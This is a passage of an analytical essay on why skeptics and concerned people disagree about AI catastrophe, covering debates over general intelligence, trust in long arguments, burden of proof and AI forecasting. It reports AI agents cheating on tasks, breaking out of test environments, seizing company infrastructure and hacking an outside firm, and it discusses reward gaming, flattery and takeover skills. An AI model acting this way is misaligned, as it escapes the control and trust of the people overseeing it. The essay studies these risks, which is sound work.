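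Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports the exchange. Hassabis accepts that any finite system has to specialize to some degree. He calls a system general if it could in principle learn anything a computer can compute, given enough time, memory and data, and he thinks human brains come close to this. He finds it more striking that brains evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess than that people play it so badly.

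LeCun and three co-authors answered two months later in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They argue that what a brain could learn with unlimited memory is irrelevant, because people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems with the memory and time they actually have. They also cite the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no learning method is best for every problem.

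LeCun and Hassabis use different standards. Most of the problems in LeCun's space never come up, and nobody would care about the answers if they did. Failing at them wouldn't make a machine less useful or dangerous if it were better than people at science, engineering and politics. The no-free-lunch theorem doesn't rule out such a machine, because the problems that matter to people share patterns that a learner can exploit.

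Goldfeder and colleagues propose that the field aim for AI that can learn to outperform people at anything important that people do, and also do useful things that people can't. They accept that AI doesn't have to be general to be powerful, and say that much of the disagreement comes from terminology rather than evidence. Someone worried about AI catastrophe could adopt their definition and remain just as worried.

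LeCun himself is unconcerned for a different reason. He told the podcast that intelligence doesn't make something want to dominate, and he has said that people would stay in charge even if AI became far more capable than they are. He rejects the premise that AI systems will have harmful goals, and his reason would still apply if intelligence were a single quantity.

Hassabis and LeCun are closer when they talk about actual systems. At Davos in January 2026, both said that current language models fall well short of human-level intelligence (Fortune, 2026). Hassabis has since said that artificial general intelligence is possible within five years, which is compatible with LeCun's claim that people who expect it in a year or two are delusional.

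### Whether superintelligence makes sense

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor call the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent. They argue that nobody has a good definition of intelligence that applies across species, let alone a way to measure it on one scale. They think power is what matters for the effects of AI, and they define it as the ability to change one's environment.

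Chilson and Schwitzgebel give a reason to doubt that a single scale of intelligence could exist. To rank two systems by overall intelligence, we have to decide how much each ability counts, and choices that seem equally sensible produce different rankings. The table shows this with invented scores out of 100.

| | Proving theorems | Writing software | Running a company | Overall, equal weights | Overall, 80% weight on running a company |
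|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled person | 30 | 50 | 80 | 53 | 72 |
| Uneven AI | 95 | 90 | 20 | 68 | 35 |
| AI that is better at everything | 99 | 97 | 85 | 94 | 88 |

The uneven AI scores higher than the person if the three abilities count equally, but much lower if running a company counts most. No fact makes either weighting correct. The AI in the last row is better at all three abilities, so it scores higher than the person under every weighting. Someone can therefore deny that intelligence has a true scale and still make the precise claim that one system is more intelligent than another.

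Scott Alexander's reply for the AI Futures Project relies on cases like the one in the last row. He cites a half-joking 2017 paper that uses the standard objections to superintelligence to argue that no machine could be larger than a person. Size, too, has several dimensions, and it isn't obvious whether a snake 40 feet long and 6 inches wide is larger than a man, but a jumbo jet clearly is. Alexander likewise sees no clear answer to whether Mozart was smarter than Einstein, but is sure that Mozart was smarter than a tree shrew.

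This answers the charge of incoherence, but it doesn't show that anyone will build the jumbo jet. Today's models are more like the snake, and the analogy can't settle whether their weak abilities will catch up with their strong ones.

### Human ability and human tools

Narayanan and Kapoor count tools, including AI, as part of human ability, so they see little sense in calling AI more intelligent than people who have its help. Wladawsky-Berger quotes their conclusion that separating intelligence into capability and power undermines the idea that human labor will become superfluous.

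In an older exchange in *Tool use and intelligence*, the researcher Tobias Baumann considers the remark that intelligence is people's only advantage over lions. He replies that the advantage comes from weapons and other tools that took thousands of years to develop, and that a lone person without technology doesn't rule the earth any more than a lion does. Lukas Gloor answers that a lion couldn't have used the tools anyway. But he accepts that intelligence achieves little in some environments, and imagines a superintelligence in the Stone Age running out of electricity before it did anything special. Baumann eventually decides that they mostly disagree about words, and that what matters is how far an AI could use the tools and knowledge people have already built up.

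Vinding (2017), in *Response to a Conversation on "Intelligence"*, goes further and sees intelligence as a collection of tools, with no special ingredient. Vinding thinks that treating it as a single thing is at the root of many fears about a sudden takeoff in AI. But Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who are among the people most concerned about AI, also describe intelligence as made of pieces, in *Isn't there something special about humans that mere machines could never emulate?* on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They draw the opposite lesson from this, that engineers can build the pieces.

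Counting tools as part of human ability is reasonable when the tools do what people want. A general's power includes the army's power only while the army obeys. People with AI can do whatever the AI can do only while it works for them, and the concerned side worries that it might stop. The definition therefore can't show that people would keep control, because it assumes they do.

A fairer comparison would set the AI that had stopped cooperating against people and all the tools they still controlled, including other AI systems. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) use roughly this standard in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, because they describe superintelligence as a system more capable than large organizations of people, and organizations have tools. They add that such a system would not be all-powerful and might not be able to cure aging, for example.

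### A few decisive skills

Concerned people also reply that an AI wouldn't have to be better than people at everything to be dangerous. Baumann doubts that there is a single measure of intelligence, but still thinks an AI could transform society by mastering enough fields, even if it never acquired good social intuition.

AI is already strong at some of the skills that seem most useful for taking control. Genewein and colleagues note that AI recently found nearly a thousand flaws in Linux, the operating system that runs most of the internet's servers. Each flaw could let someone with limited access to a machine take it over. The AI also drafted repairs, so this skill helps defenders too, but only if they install the repairs before an attacker strikes.

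Only the statistical claim matters here, not the causal one. Suppose that taking control requires five skills: breaking into computers, making money, deceiving people, directing other people's work and planning over many months. Suppose also that a particular AI has an even chance of being superhuman at each. If the skills are independent, the chance that it is superhuman at all five is 0.5⁵, or about 3 percent. If they are perfectly correlated, the chance is 50 percent.

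Independent skills would also give people more warning. There would be a 94 percent chance that the AI has some of the five skills but not all of them, and such a system might try to take control and fail, which would alert everyone. If the skills always came together, no AI would have only some of them. The strong correlations between AI benchmarks are therefore mildly bad news, although the benchmarks mostly test mathematics, coding and knowledge, and hardly test making money or directing other people. An AI could also make up for a missing skill by paying somebody who has it.

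Skeptics can reply that no skill at thinking brings as much power as the concerned side assumes. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that billions of people needed millennia of observing, testing and correcting to build human knowledge. Language models have now absorbed most of it, so the paper predicts diminishing returns from further training on it. Much of the world is also chaotic, and more computing power can't extract a good forecast from noisy data.

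This argument is stronger for some abilities than for others. An AI managing an economy or developing a drug would have to wait for the world to respond. An AI looking for a flaw in a program can try an attack on its own copy of the program and see at once whether it worked, and a computer can check a mathematical proof in the same way. So an AI could become superhuman at breaking into computers even if it never became much better than people at predicting a recession.

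### The five tests

The belief that intelligence is a single quantity is a poor candidate for a hinge, because people who hold it can name findings that would count against it. If companies found that each gain in coding made a model worse at law and medicine, the statistical claim would be false for AI. People can also support the belief with things they are more certain of, such as a table of test scores, which no one needs to do for the claim that the earth has a past.

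Whether people think of intelligence as a single quantity influences what they count as evidence. Someone who does may take an AI's proof of a famous theorem as a sign that AI will soon be able to outwit governments, while someone who doesn't will take it as evidence only about AI's ability in mathematics. But the concerned side doesn't seem to rely on this inference very much. In the 2023 forecasting project, the median concerned participant expected to learn nothing about the risk of catastrophe from AI solving famous open problems in mathematics. Some of them may have thought AI would solve these problems whatever the risk, but the answer is still odd if their fears rest on treating intelligence as a single quantity.

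People on both sides also give the belief up easily in the middle of an argument, which people don't usually do with hinges. Alexander says he isn't sure how much of a crux it is, and Goldfeder and colleagues drop the word "general" but keep the idea of a superhuman machine.

Most of the dispute disappears when the two sides replace "intelligence" with named abilities. Narayanan and Kapoor consider superintelligence incoherent, yet in Asterisk they and the *AI 2027* team signed a joint statement that defines strong AGI by a list of abilities. The same change reduces the argument between LeCun and Hassabis to little more than a difference over dates.

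One disagreement remains after the change of words. Narayanan and Kapoor regard strong AGI as a property of a system and its environment together, so they still expect limits outside the laboratory to slow it down. *AI 2027* still does not predict this slowdown. The remaining question is how far training on tasks that a computer can check, such as proofs and programs, also improves abilities that people can check only slowly, such as running a business or negotiating a treaty.

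AI companies can investigate this more directly than psychologists can investigate *g*. Psychologists can't control everything children learn as they grow up, but a company can take two copies of the same model, train one much further in mathematics and code, and have both run small businesses for a year. If the extra training made no difference to the businesses, the skeptic would have good evidence that these abilities are separate. If the model with the extra training ran the better business, that would support the causal claim for AI, and the concerned person could reasonably expect the decisive skills to arrive together.

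## How far abstract argument can be trusted, and who bears the burden of proof

An AI company can train two copies of a model differently and see which runs a business better, but it can't safely build an AI more capable than everyone to see whether people stay in control. Predicting the outcome beforehand requires an argument whose steps nobody has tested together. In the 2023 forecasting project, concerned participants gave such arguments more weight than skeptics did. Trust in abstract argument looks more like a hinge than the other two candidates do, because it determines which reasons a person counts at all.

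### How small doubts multiply

Arithmetic gives skeptics some support. If a conclusion needs six independent premises and each is 80 percent likely, the chance that all six are true is 0.8⁶, or 26 percent. If each is 60 percent likely, the chance is under 5 percent. Listeners often skip this multiplication. They find each premise more likely than not and assume the conclusion is too. *The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem* (2016) discusses this error.

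Some people who are concerned about AI catastrophe do multiply the probabilities of the steps in their argument. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, breaks the case into six premises about what happens by 2070 and gives each a probability that assumes the earlier premises are true.

| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can afford to build very capable AI that makes plans and understands how power works | 65% | 65% |
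| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Making it safe is much harder than making it attractive to use but prone to seeking power | 40% | 21% |
| Some of these systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Small changes to the premises' probabilities change the total a lot. Raising the 65s to 75, the 80 to 92 and the 40s to 46 would double the total to about 10 percent. It is hard to imagine evidence showing that 46 is a better figure than 40. Carlsmith's low and high guesses produce totals from about 1 to 40 percent, and he says that his central estimate varies between 1 and 10 percent, depending partly on his mood. In May 2022, a year after he first released the report, he put the risk above 10 percent.

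Carlsmith shares some of the skeptics' suspicion. His scenario seems to him a very specific way for things to go, and he thinks such visions of the future generally turn out wrong. He also notes that most of the people he discusses it with already worry about the risk. He tried to allow for both doubts in his estimates and still found the risk disturbing.

### When being convinced is no evidence

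Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, once wrote a defense of ignoring good arguments, *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, on the blog Slate Star Codex. He recalls being convinced by Immanuel Velikovsky's radically different ancient history, then by the rebuttals, and then by the rebuttals to the rebuttals. He stopped going back and forth after reading other cranks, who all seemed to have proved their theories even though they contradicted each other. For example, the story of Noah's flood can't be a memory of both the fall of Atlantis and a change in the earth's orbit. Alexander concluded that he couldn't tell good arguments from bad ones in this field, so he accepted what archaeologists think.

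He was reasoning as a Bayesian should. If false arguments convince someone as often as true ones do, being convinced has a likelihood ratio of 1 and shouldn't change the probability they assign to the conclusion. Suppose a more discerning skeptic finds 90 percent of true arguments convincing and 45 percent of false ones. The ratio is then 2, so a

 starting probability of 0.12 percent would rise to about 0.24 percent. This skeptic could admit to finding the case for AI catastrophe convincing, update correctly, and still seem to have ignored it.

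Alexander mostly limits his policy to fields where he knows little and deceptive arguments are common. He also admits that the policy has a drawback, since only people who take strange arguments seriously can discover that something everyone believes is wrong.

The policy is harder to follow for AI than for ancient history. An amateur historian can defer to archaeologists, who agree that Velikovsky was wrong, but AI researchers disagree about catastrophe. A person who ignores all the arguments still has to decide whether to base their prior on past inventions or on extinct species.

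### Numbers without a method

In an earlier essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor object to the probabilities themselves. They say a forecaster can base a probability on past cases, a reliable model of the world, or personal judgment. Past cases don't help much, because nothing like extinction by AI has happened. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. That leaves judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

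A forecaster's good record doesn't show that their estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe is accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability, and another who does the same but never goes below 1 percent. To be 95 percent sure of seeing the first forecaster ahead, we would need about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another. So a forecaster could have an excellent record and still overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000.

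This is a strong objection to treating either 20 percent or 0.12 percent as a measurement, but it doesn't show that the risk is low. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that forecasters overstate the risk, partly because people who think AI will be enormously powerful are more likely to study it. They deliberately leave aside reasons why forecasters might understate it, on the grounds that people who want to restrict others' freedom have to justify their estimates. It is reasonable to demand that of a government, but looking for errors in only one direction is a poor way to estimate a probability, because errors in the other direction go uncorrected.

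Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. Englander, a reader of their essay, replied that uncertainty applies to this claim too, so they can't be confident about it either. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, defends numerical forecasts because they let people track who has been right about AI progress. Narayanan and Kapoor accept such forecasts, but they don't think skill at predicting AI's next abilities is much evidence of skill at predicting extinction.

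### How a long argument can understate a risk

Multiplication can also make a likely event look unlikely. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination, gave each a 50 percent chance, and arrived at about 2 percent. After Trump had passed four of them, Silver's method implied a 25 percent chance, while prediction markets gave him 74 percent, and he went on to win the nomination. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. A candidate who passes four hard stages is probably stronger than the forecaster thought, so the forecaster should raise the chances for the remaining stages. People also overlook other ways to reach the outcome, and they hesitate to give any stage a chance as high as 95 percent, so they can lower the probability of almost anything by listing more stages.

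Premises about AI may depend on each other. Suppose six premises are each 90 percent likely if advanced AI is hard to control and 30 percent likely if it is easy, and are otherwise independent. Someone who thinks the two cases are equally probable will give each premise a 60 percent chance. The chance that all six are true is 53 percent in the hard case and 0.07 percent in the easy case, which averages about 27 percent. Treating the premises as fully independent would give less than 5 percent.

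Carlsmith guards against this by estimating the probability of each premise on the assumption that the earlier ones are true, though he admits that it is hard to imagine properly how one would update on them. He also treats 5 percent as a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true. But he warns that stating an argument in very few premises can hide how much has to go wrong.

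Yudkowsky may be too harsh in calling the method a fallacy. One of his targets, Jeff Kaufman, had used many stages to estimate the chance that cryonics works, meaning that people frozen after death could one day be revived. Kaufman replied that he had used conditional probabilities and that there was one main route to success. He wanted more examples of the method going wrong before anyone called it a fallacy. Silver's forecast is a memorable failure, but forecasters who give many events a 2 percent chance should expect a few of them to happen.

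In the example about control, the risk is either 53 percent or almost nothing, and 27 percent is only the average of the two. Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, thinks such averages mislead when the uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude. His best estimate of the risk from out-of-control AI is 1.6 percent, but he prefers to show the whole spread, in which the risk is more likely than not to be below 3 percent. The spread helps show what to investigate, but a government that has to choose a policy before it knows whether control is hard still needs the average.

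A catastrophe might also happen in more than one way. With three independent routes to harm at 10 percent each, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9³, or 27 percent. Listing more routes raises the total, and *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that slight overestimates for each route add up. A person who gives 5 percent to anything they can't rule out, and thinks of ten independent routes, arrives at 40 percent. If each route really has a 1 percent chance, the total is under 10 percent. The routes may also share a cause, and if the three 10 percent routes always occur together or not at all, the total is 10 percent.

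The best reason to listen to abstract arguments is that an event has no track record before it first happens. *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI* draws a comparison with the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, nine years before anyone produced one, and realized it could be used to make a bomb. He didn't know which element would work, and looked into beryllium and indium, which don't. Anyone who waited for a precedent would have dismissed him. But people remember Szilard because he was right, and he was building on physics that laboratories had tested, whereas nobody has a tested theory of what highly capable AI will try to do.

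### Sequence thinking and cluster thinking

In *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, described two ways of using arguments. Sequence thinking means building one model of a problem, making a best guess at each step and accepting whatever follows. Cluster thinking means looking at the problem from several perspectives and weighing their conclusions, while limiting the influence of uncertain perspectives on the decision, however dramatic their conclusions.

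Karnofsky compares a charity that vaccinates children with one that does research to make space colonization more likely. A sequence thinker puts a value on space colonization and cuts the result by 95 percent because it is so uncertain. The sequence thinker then makes further cuts of 75, 80 and 95 percent to allow for the charity's competence, expert opinion and the record of similar charities. This leaves one part in 8,000, but the original number was so large that the space charity still ranks higher. A cluster thinker treats the calculation as weak evidence for the space charity. The vaccination charity has more reliable evidence in its favor, such as expert support and a better record for charities of its type, so the cluster thinker prefers it.

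Karnofsky thinks cluster thinking leads to better decisions, because one badly misjudged step can ruin a sequence of reasoning. For example, the economist Robin Hanson supports cryonics with ten propositions, each of which he considers 50 to 80 percent likely. If the probability of one of them should be 1 in 100,000 instead, the whole calculation is worthless. But Karnofsky considers sequence thinking better for discussion, new ideas and deep understanding, and he thinks the world has too little of it.

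Many skeptics about AI sound like cluster thinkers. They may grant that they can't find a mistake in the argument for catastrophe and still give it little weight. Karnofsky's account partly supports them. But cluster thinking is a method for making decisions, and he says that it often doesn't produce a belief about how likely something is. It also doesn't automatically turn an uncertain probability into a very low one. A skeptic therefore can't justify an estimate of 0.12 percent just by pointing out that the argument is shaky, and needs separate evidence that people will keep control.

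### Using argument to defend argument

If someone asks why they should trust a long chain of reasoning, any answer will be more reasoning. Philosophers call this *epistemic circularity*, and Henry's defense of scripture is circular in the same way.

People who distrust argument have the same problem. Alexander uses an argument to conclude that he should ignore arguments, and the calculation about six premises is abstract too. Karnofsky tries to be consistent by defending cluster thinking with many separate considerations instead of a single proof, but this will mainly persuade readers who already think that way. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that every way of justifying a probability requires both parties to share assumptions that nobody can prove.

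Trust in reasoning itself does look like a hinge, but both sides share it. They differ over how quickly that trust should fall as an argument gets longer and further from anything people have tested. Even this difference doesn't match the two camps very well. Alexander, who is on the concerned side, defended ignoring arguments. Hanson supports cryonics with a ten-step argument, yet a comment quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* put his estimate of the chance of AI doom below 1 percent and Yudkowsky's above 99. ("FOOM" is slang for a sudden explosion in AI's abilities.) So people don't seem to apply one fixed level of trust to every subject.

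### What theorists predicted about AI

We can partly escape the circle by checking earlier arguments against what happened, since theorists wrote about advanced AI long before it existed. This assumes that the past accuracy of such arguments is some guide to their future accuracy, but both sides reason that way anyway.

*How prescient was the early AI safety community?* (2026) attempts such a comparison. It reports Claude's assessments of four documents from before 2015, including Yudkowsky's 2006 essay on AI and global risk and Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Claude judged those two works mostly right about the general nature of the problem but mostly wrong about the form the technology would take.

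One successful prediction was that AI systems would game their reward by scoring well without doing what people wanted. In 2016, OpenAI described a program that learned to circle and collect points in a boat-racing game instead of finishing the race. Ten years later, according to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), large groups of OpenAI's agents worked together to cheat on their tasks.

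In 2008 the researcher Steve Omohundro made an early argument for instrumental convergence, predicting that AI systems would tend to acquire resources and protect themselves. Some of this has since happened. In 2026 hundreds of OpenAI agents disobeyed their instructions, broke out of isolated test environments and took over parts of the company's infrastructure. They then reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

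The theorists were less accurate about what AI would be like. According to the Cosmos Institute, critics often say that early alignment research imagined systems that pursue an explicit goal and have to get any values from outside. Companies instead train language models on huge amounts of human writing, which is full of moral judgments, and Harry Law of the institute argues that the models absorb some of these norms as they learn. Early writers also expected a program that would rapidly rewrite its own code, whereas language models have improved over several years as companies spent more on computing power. Some of the predicted dates were also wrong. In 1993 the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within 30 years.

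A concerned person can say that the theorists got the important part right. They predicted how AI would misbehave by argument alone, when critics could dismiss the idea as science fiction, and the behavior appeared even though the technology was different. A skeptic can reply that the different technology may mean the behavior has different causes. Agents that learned from human text might cheat because people do, and engineers might be able to train that out of them. The skeptic can also say that people stopped the agents. The concerned person will answer that the agents began breaking out in May and OpenAI didn't disclose it until the end of July.

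The two sides also read less dramatic evidence differently, such as the tendency of AI models to flatter their users. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, sees this as too much deference to people, the opposite of what a power-seeking system would show. Someone worried about catastrophe might call it another case of gaming the reward, since the model has learned to win approval instead of telling the truth. Researchers could test who is right by checking whether models still flatter people when approval no longer helps them.

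In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good proposed that recursive self-improvement could lead to an intelligence explosion. Sixty years later, El Louadi found no sustained self-improvement and no break in the trend, and concluded that people should become more skeptical of a near-term catastrophe. How much more skeptical they should become depends on what the theory predicted. Suppose someone gave the theory a 20 percent chance of being right, and thought the explosion had an even chance of beginning by 2025 if the theory was right and no chance if it was wrong. Seeing no explosion then has a likelihood ratio of 0.5 and lowers their estimate to about 11 percent. If they never expected the explosion to begin before AI could do most AI research, the ratio is close to 1 and their estimate barely changes.

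El Louadi's record also soon became outdated. A year later, METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in pace, largely because AI was helping with the research. El Louadi had not found such a speedup. People still directed the research, so it wasn't the autonomous self-improvement Good described.

Claude's assessment is not conclusive. The person who asked for it didn't vet the results and chose documents from only one side, so it doesn't show whether the theorists did better than skeptics writing at the same time. Claude's main conclusion about the fourth document, a 2013 conversation, was that Yudkowsky was "simultaneously the most wrong and the most prescient person in the room". Anthropic, which makes Claude, has an interest in the assessment because its chief executive took part in that conversation.

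The successful predictions give skeptics a reason to trust the theorists more about how AI systems behave. They give weaker support to the later steps of the argument, in which the misbehavior grows until people permanently lose control. Nobody can check that prediction without either living through the loss of control or waiting a very long time.

### Who has to prove what

When people disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is, they often argue about who has to prove their case. Marc Andreessen says that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof. In *Why They Disagree*, the language models had to add his unstated premise that AI destroying humanity is an extraordinary claim. That premise determines who has to provide the proof. Someone who finds it extraordinary that people could keep control of something smarter than themselves would ask Andreessen for proof instead.

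Narayanan and Kapoor give a political reason for putting the burden of proof on people who want restrictions. They think a liberal democracy shouldn't limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They would want to examine low estimates of the risk just as closely if somebody used them to justify restrictions. According to the Cosmos Institute, writers such as Dean Ball and Tyler Cowen give a more practical reason. They think rules written now would tie society to predictions nobody can trust, and that people will learn more by responding to specific harms as they appear.

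Other dangerous industries put the burden of proof on developers. As *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) explains, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires reactor designers to show that they expect a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years. They do this with a *safety case*, a structured argument backed by evidence. Anthropic promised to make a similar "affirmative case" for AI that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, showing that it had reduced the risks from misaligned goals to an acceptable level. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Anthropic 10 percent for its evidence on this part of its policy, because the company hadn't defined what would count as success or how it would collect the evidence.

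A safety case for superintelligence would have to rely heavily on abstract argument, and so would a case that it is dangerous, because the decisive test would be to build the system and see what happens. If people distrust abstract argument, neither side can prove its case, and whoever has the burden of proof loses. Whether people allow superintelligence then depends on whether they demand proof of safety or proof of danger.

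Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, divides an estimate into evidence for a catastrophe, evidence against it, and ignorance. This division helps show how much depends on who bears the burden of proof. An expert who says 25 percent might mean 25 percent for, 75 percent against and no ignorance. Another who says 25 percent might mean 0.1 percent for, 0.3 percent against and 99.6 percent ignorance, which has the same one-to-three ratio of for to against. If a government consults the second expert and requires proof of danger, it will find only 0.1 percent support for a catastrophe. If it requires proof of safety instead, the support is still only 0.3 percent.

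### A rule for acting and a belief about the world

A burden of proof is a rule for what to do when people don't know. A juror can think a defendant is 70 percent likely to be guilty and still be right to acquit. An airline can ground a plane until engineers inspect it, even if it doesn't believe the plane would crash. The juror would be mistaken only if she then concluded that the defendant must be innocent because nobody had proved his guilt.

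People in the AI debate sometimes make the juror's mistake. A skeptic may go from saying that nobody has proved the danger to saying that it is tiny, and a concerned person may go from saying that nobody has proved AI safe to treating catastrophe as likely. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarizes a short case for concern by the researcher Alex Flint that mixes a rule with beliefs. Flint believes that highly capable AI is likely this century, that rapid shifts in power have been dangerous in the past, and that companies competing for profit add to the risk. Evidence can count for or against all of these beliefs. He also holds that prudence demands precaution, which is a rule that a person can accept while thinking catastrophe unlikely.

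Which rule is best depends on how bad each mistake would be. The reactor standard, for example, sets a limit of one chance in 10,000 a year. If we spread the skeptics' 0.12 percent evenly over the 77 years from 2023 to 2100, it comes to about one in 64,000 a year, which would meet that limit. The concerned group's 20 percent comes to about one in 345 a year, which would far exceed it. But a meltdown wouldn't end humanity, and if a regulator made the limit a hundred times stricter for a danger that could, the skeptics' figure would exceed it too. The two groups would still disagree about the risk, but their disagreement would no longer decide whether AI met the standard.

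If two people give a catastrophe the same probability but set different thresholds for acting on it, they disagree about the downsides of acting, about values, or about the proper role of government. More research on AI could change their view of some downsides, such as what would be lost through delay, but it can't determine how much weight they should give to freedom or to future generations.

### The five tests

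How far people trust abstract argument clearly meets one test for a hinge, because it determines what they count as evidence. Andreessen dismisses claims without testable predictions as religious speculation, so a better argument of the same kind won't persuade him. The disagreement is also about more than wording. If both sides replaced the term "abstract argument" with a description of six steps that nobody has observed in such a capable system, they would still give those steps different weight.

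Something more certain could support the commitment only if we describe it narrowly. Any defense of reasoning in general has to use reasoning, but people can defend a particular level of distrust of abstract argument with examples they are surer of, such as Silver's forecast, Szilard's bomb or the predictions about AI.

Most skeptics can also name a finding that would change their views. Rosenberg and colleagues found that theoretical arguments for AI risk typically didn't persuade skeptics, but that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities confirming those arguments would. Such a demonstration should also make skeptics trust the theorists' next prediction a little more. A skeptic who accepted every demonstration but never gave the theory any credit would be treating distrust of it as a hinge. A concerned person who dismissed every failed prediction as a detail about the technology would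 likewise be treating trust in the theory as a hinge.

Some people who have changed how far they trust long arguments can say why. Karnofsky at first resisted what people focused on the long-term future believed about which global catastrophic risks were most worrying, because their views seemed to rest on naive chains of logic. He gave those views more weight after learning that people had researched them more thoroughly than he had thought.

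## Who changed their mind as AI advanced, and why

Karnofsky changed his mind when he learned more about other people's research. Since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, everyone in the dispute has also been able to learn from AI itself. We can therefore apply the fifth test for a hinge by looking at who has given up a view since then and whether they can say why.

In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that skeptical computer scientists twenty years ago expected plenty of warning before any AI takeover. First, AI agents would break out of containment and conspire to hack websites, and AI would solve major mathematical problems, perhaps even a Millennium Prize problem. They said that would be the time to panic. Aaronson thinks these things have now happened, and he has updated his views. He is exasperated by people who reply that of course AI can do all this, and then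 name some new ability that would *really* make them reconsider.

People who keep changing the test AI must pass may be protecting a hinge. But a skeptic can be wrong about what AI can do, admit it, and still consistently think it won't cause a catastrophe. What AI can do, how soon it will do more, and whether this ends badly are separate questions. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano answers the last two separately. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano sees a 1 in 3 chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year. He puts the chance of a disastrous end at 50 percent if companies proceed as fast as they can. Someone could accept his first estimate and put the second at 1 percent.

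### Forecasting as a test case

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in 2025 that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools (quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, 2026). They predicted the same for persuading people to act against their own self-interest. The forecasting prediction follows from their worldview, in which people already perform close to the limit at many tasks because chance makes part of the outcome unpredictable for anyone.

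There might be a limit to how much AI can improve forecasts. Forecasters often use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. Suppose the favorite in each of many elections has a 70 percent chance of winning, and nobody can find out more than that. A perfect forecaster says 70 percent and scores 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21 on average. A forecaster who says 60 percent averages 0.22, so no AI could improve on that by more than 0.01.

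But suppose a diligent researcher could learn that half of the favorites have a 95 percent chance and the other half 45 percent. A forecaster who knew this would score about 0.15, a large improvement. So the prediction depends on how much useful information people leave unread. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) describes an AI forecaster that read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and monitored Vatican newsletters for another.

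Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, has never found a decisive refutation of this prediction. He treats AI forecasting as a test case. If AI reaches the level of the best human forecasters and then stops improving, the human level may be special in some way, and AI may stop there at other skills too. If it keeps improving, we should expect it to pass the human level at other skills as well. In July 2026, he expected a decisive answer within two years.

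That month, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41, meaning that if the system were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, luck would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed 41 percent of the time. A noisy comparison can miss a real difference, so this result doesn't show that the two are equally accurate. The institute says the results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

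*Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, raised several objections. The institute last collected human forecasts in July 2024 and uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with AI forecasts on newer questions. The superforecasters also worked largely alone and barely updated their forecasts, although research has found that teams do better. Some questions were about matters like whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup. One earlier model's forecasts had correlated at 0.994 with the prediction-market prices it was given, so it may have been copying them. Good Judgment has an obvious interest here, but its objections about question topics and teamwork bear directly on the prediction, which specifies geopolitical events and mentions teams.

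The institute promised a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Good Judgment doubts that another single round would help for long, since the AI systems would keep improving while the human scores stayed the same. Metaculus avoids this problem by having professional forecasters and AI bots answer the same questions in the same season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bot team's average score against the professionals, with zero meaning they did equally well.

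| Season | Bot team's score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The professionals' lead in summer 2026 is far too small to be statistically significant, though four of the ten individually beat every bot. The bots were far behind when Narayanan and Kapoor published their prediction in April 2025, but a year later they had nearly caught up.

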